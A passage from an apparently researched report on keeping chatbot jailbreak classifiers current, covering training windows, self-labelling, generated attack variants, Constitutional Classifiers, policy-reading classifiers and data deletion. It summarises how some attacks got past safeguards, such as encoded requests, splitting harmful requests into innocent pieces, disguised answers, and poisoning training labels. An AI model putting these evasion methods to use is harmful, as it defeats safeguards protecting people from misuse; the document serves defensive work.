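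Smaller models benefited much less from their own labels. TinyLlama, about a third the size of the larger model, caught 99.7% with human labels but 94.6% with its own, compared with 93.5% when it was never retrained. A version of the larger model in which only the final layer could change caught 99.9% with human labels and 95.6% with its own, which was slightly worse than without retraining. An operator who wants a cheap detector may therefore have to spend more on labelling.

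Each of these variations ran only once. Across ten runs of the main experiment, the detection rate without retraining had a margin of error of two percentage points, so a one-point gap from that baseline means little. With retraining, the rate varied by less than a tenth of a point, so the drop from 99.8% to 97.8% is more convincing.

The self-labelled detector failed most clearly on attacks unlike anything in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods in which a program searches for text that makes a model comply. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. Retraining the detector on its own labels wouldn't fix this, because it would label most of these attacks as benign.

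They therefore built a second system that tests what a prompt does:

1. Look only at prompts that led the chatbot to give a harmful answer.
2. Separate the harmful question from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful questions into the same text, one at a time, and send each to a model.
4. Flag the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different types of harm.

This monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It has no training window because it isn't trained on past attacks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It was less accurate on the ordinary jailbreaks, catching 95.9% of the successful ones at a 1% false positive rate. It is probably best used to find new kinds of attack for reviewers to label and add to the detector's training set.

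### What a sliding window might have done

Piet and colleagues always trained on all the data collected so far and never tested a sliding window. They note that their steadily growing training set could make the method too expensive over several years. Retraining weekly for one year means processing 1,378 weeks' worth of data with a growing window (1 + 2 + … + 52), but only 202 with a four-week sliding window. Their dataset contains fewer than 24,000 prompts, so they could ignore the extra processing, but a large AI company couldn't.

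Running the missing comparison on their data wouldn't settle the question for attackers who respond to the detector. The simulation randomly draws ten jailbreaks a day, or 280 in four weeks. A prompt that makes up a steady 0.5% of the draws has about a one in four chance of not appearing in a given four-week window. A detector trained only on that window might miss the prompt when it reappears, but the prompt reappears by chance. Real attackers may return to a prompt because the detector no longer catches it.

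The study also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which removes one of the strongest reasons to delete old examples, and that attackers don't adapt to the detector, which removes one of the strongest reasons to keep them. The results support frequent retraining, with the detector's own labels if drift is slow, but they are little help in deciding how far back the training data should go.

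### Regenerating an attack from one example

An operator may not need to store thousands of old attacks if a language model can write new ones like them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea as an alternative to building a defence that resists every jailbreak from the start. Their best method works as follows:

1. Find a successful jailbreak by reviewing the chatbot's answers afterwards.
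2. Ask a language model to summarise the strategy, then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. Fine-tune the input classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.
4. Set the threshold so that the classifier refuses no more requests than before.

One study tested six attack strategies against three chatbots. With one observed example per strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions less than 1/15 as often. In one strategy, attackers encode their requests. The training examples used two common codes, and the modified attacks used Morse code.

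Peng and colleagues found that variety in the training set mattered more than the number of examples. When they filled the set with copies of the observed jailbreaks instead of new variants, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they tried 1,000 times to generate variants of each strategy.

Generating variants from a few examples is a form of replay that needs very little storage. In the earlier example, the company had 2,000 training places for 50 older attack families. It could store a few reviewed examples of each family and generate 40 fresh variants per family at every retraining. The variants will resemble the stored examples, so a family whose members differ a lot needs more stored examples. Peng and colleagues trained on all six strategies together, so their experiment doesn't show whether a classifier would forget the first strategies after several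 later updates. The company can guard against forgetting by including variants of every old family at each retraining.

Generating variants also magnifies mistakes and poisoning. If an attacker gets a harmless prompt into the set of confirmed jailbreaks, the operator may generate 1,000 similar prompts and train the classifier to block them all. A person should check each example before the operator generates variants from it. Any cap on how much data one source can supply should also count the variants made from that source's examples.

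The method works only after somebody has noticed the new attack, and Peng and colleagues point out that this may be too late if a single harmful answer can do great damage. AI companies therefore look for new attacks. Anthropic pays people who report jailbreaks that work on many requests, hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets, and has prepared several options for a rapid response. In July 2026, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts to use one such technique, which had previously led the US government to impose export controls.

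*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic method, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer and rates the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

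A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 wrong flags in a million harmless conversations, which is too many for automatic blocking. But each flag comes with a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases. Since June 2026 the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Like the monitor that tests prompts, it can supply new attack examples without depending on what the trained classifiers already recognise.

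### Training on examples made from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from rules instead of observed attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list, which they call a constitution, of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping somebody buy restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for each topic. The researchers varied these by translating, rewording and applying known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. They used the results to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the chatbot's answers.

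The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers worked well against attacks it had not trained on. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test that used techniques Sharma and colleagues had left out of the training data, including some that were entirely new. When they noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers quickly without collecting data by hand.

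For such a classifier, the rules and the list of jailbreak techniques replace old data. If a rule changes, the operator edits its text and generates a new training set, so no labels from the old rule remain. If an old attack returns, the classifier should still recognise it as long as its technique is on the list. Choosing between a sliding and a growing window then means deciding whether to remove old techniques from the list. The operator has much less reason to remove them than to delete old examples, because a list of 200 techniques takes almost no storage and the operator decides how many examples to generate from each.

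The list still has to cover what attackers do. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of these classifiers. In one, attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent. In the other, they had the chatbot disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. The main fix was to give a single classifier both the request and the answer, while still training it on artificial examples made in the same way.

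Changing the training window would have done little here, as with an attack that looks identical to legitimate traffic. A classifier that sees only the answer can't learn to detect a disguise that makes sense only alongside the request. In tests with paid attackers, the old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. At the old rate, the new system would have had about four serious failures, so part of the improvement may be chance.

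A later version runs a very small classifier on all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a larger one. The small classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers it produces while processing text). Together, the two classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025 and added 3.5% as much computing as the first-generation system did. Attackers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts.

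With the probe, the operator has a new reason to keep the text of old examples. Different models produce different activations for the same text, so activations saved from one chatbot can't be used to train a probe on its successor. The operator needs either the original text or a way to regenerate it. The number of examples seems less important, at least for a model this simple. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that more examples didn't help. However, Sharma and colleagues found that more training data made a substantial difference for the larger first-generation classifiers.

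Harmless traffic is harder to replace with artificial examples. Sharma and colleagues paid contractors for harmless data instead of training on customers' conversations. Anthropic's web page about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the contractors' queries as a fixed set, which doesn't follow changes in what people ask about, such as the surge in questions on Election Day. An early prototype refused about 44% of real traffic, mainly because the researchers had put catching attacks first. They lowered the rate to about 1.7% in an improved version for the same topics by setting new thresholds, varying the training data more and greatly expanding the list of permitted topics. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could still improve their classifiers.

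A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction from artificial data. If a language model wrote all the attacks and people wrote all the harmless requests, the classifier might learn to tell machine writing from human writing. Having the same model write both, as Sharma and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Real attacks therefore remain valuable for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers, none of whom had contributed exchanges to the training data. This is stricter than splitting the exchanges at random, because one person's attempts often resemble each other. An operator with stored attacks can similarly generate training data from the list of techniques and check whether the classifier catches the real attacks. If it misses one, either the list is incomplete or the generated examples are too unlike real attacks.

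### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-reading classifier receives the rules together with the text it has to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two such models that anyone can download. They reason about whether a message breaks a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI uses a similar internal system, Safety Reasoner, and can change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often begins with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

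Other developers have built variations on this design. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that lets an operator choose the forbidden categories and the sensitivity for each request. With *SingGuard* (2026), an operator can also narrow or widen an existing rule or add a new one while the system is running.

This approach helps most when a policy changes. After a change like the one to Anthropic's rules on vote targeting, a classifier that reads the policy needs only the new text. Its developers can also keep training on old examples if they store each label with the rule that applied at the time. The label for a request from October remains correct as long as the October rule is part of the input. Changing labels are then no longer a reason to use a sliding window. The training method in *SingGuard* changes the policy attached to an example and, where necessary, its label, so the model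 has to learn to follow the policy text instead of memorising one set of rules.

Old labels also cause problems in testing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test on messages that OpenAI had published in 2022. The company had to adapt one of its current policies for this test because the rules had changed since then. An operator who saves every version of the policy can avoid some of this work.

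However, a policy text describes what users may not ask for, but usually not how they might disguise a request. Whether the classifier recognizes an old disguise depends on what the underlying model learned in training, which the operator may not know. The operator should test each new version of the model on stored attacks, even if nobody trains on them any more.

Attackers can also write text that addresses the classifier directly. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models say a phrase that their instructions prohibited. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, each less often than the general model OpenAI had developed it from. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, so the figures may not apply when they classify text, but such attacks are worth including in the stored test set.

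OpenAI has observed that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard on some tasks, and it recommends considering them for complex risks. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant conversations and sends only those to Safety Reasoner.

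The training window still matters for those small classifiers, because Safety Reasoner never receives a conversation that they miss. Recognising that a conversation is about biology is easier than judging whether it is harmful. But an attacker can disguise the topic too, so the classifiers' training data should include old disguises.

Newer systems may make the first stage less necessary. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds the relevant section of a large policy and judges the text against it, in 58 milliseconds on average. It was right in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases. The model is fast enough to check every request, but it may not be accurate enough for automatic blocking. If it made mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless cases, its false positive rate would be about 6%, roughly 60 times the 0.1% that Piet and colleagues aimed for.

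### When the operator has to delete user data

An operator may have to delete old conversations even if training on them would improve the classifier. Lebichot and colleagues described this problem for payment records, and conversations with a chatbot can be at least as private. Piet and colleagues also cited privacy restrictions as their reason for building a dataset from public sources instead of testing their detector on an AI company's own traffic.

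A deletion deadline turns a growing window into a sliding one. Suppose a company must delete conversations after 30 days and reviewers need two weeks to label them. At each retraining, the company has labels only for conversations between 14 and 30 days old, which is about 16 days of data. That is far too short to cover the earlier example, in which rotating attack methods disappear for 18 weeks at a time.

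The deadline affects some safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | What it needs from users' conversations | What can replace them after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained on its own labels | All past prompts | Saved versions of the detector |
| Rapid response | One or a few examples of each attack | Generated variants or a description of the method |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Recent traffic for measuring false positives | Rules, a list of techniques and contractors' queries |
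| Policy-reading classifier | Labelled cases for testing | Policy texts and artificial test cases |

The company can prepare for deletion by having an analyst write a short description of each new attack method while the original is still available. A language model can then generate examples from the description. This is safer than generating them directly from a user's message, from which the model might copy names or other private details. The company should ask its lawyers whether the law treats the generated examples as user data. The analyst should also check that the examples still work against the chatbot before the original is deleted, while the two can still be compared.

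Some companies may have permission to keep flagged conversations longer than unflagged ones. Their training data would then cover a longer period for attacks than for harmless requests, so the classifier may learn to treat old-fashioned requests as suspicious. The company would still delete the attacks it missed along with ordinary traffic, so if it discovers a new method in June, it can't search January's unflagged conversations for earlier uses. Running slower, more thorough checks shortly before the deletion deadline would identify some of these attacks in time to keep them.

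Deletion also prevents the company from testing its choices on last year's traffic, so it has to run competing versions side by side on current traffic and save their scores before the conversations expire. One version could train on the latest 16 days of labelled conversations, and another on the same conversations plus generated examples of older attacks. Ordinary traffic would show whether the generated examples cause more false positives. To measure how much they help detect old attacks that return, the company would need testers to try the old methods on both versions.
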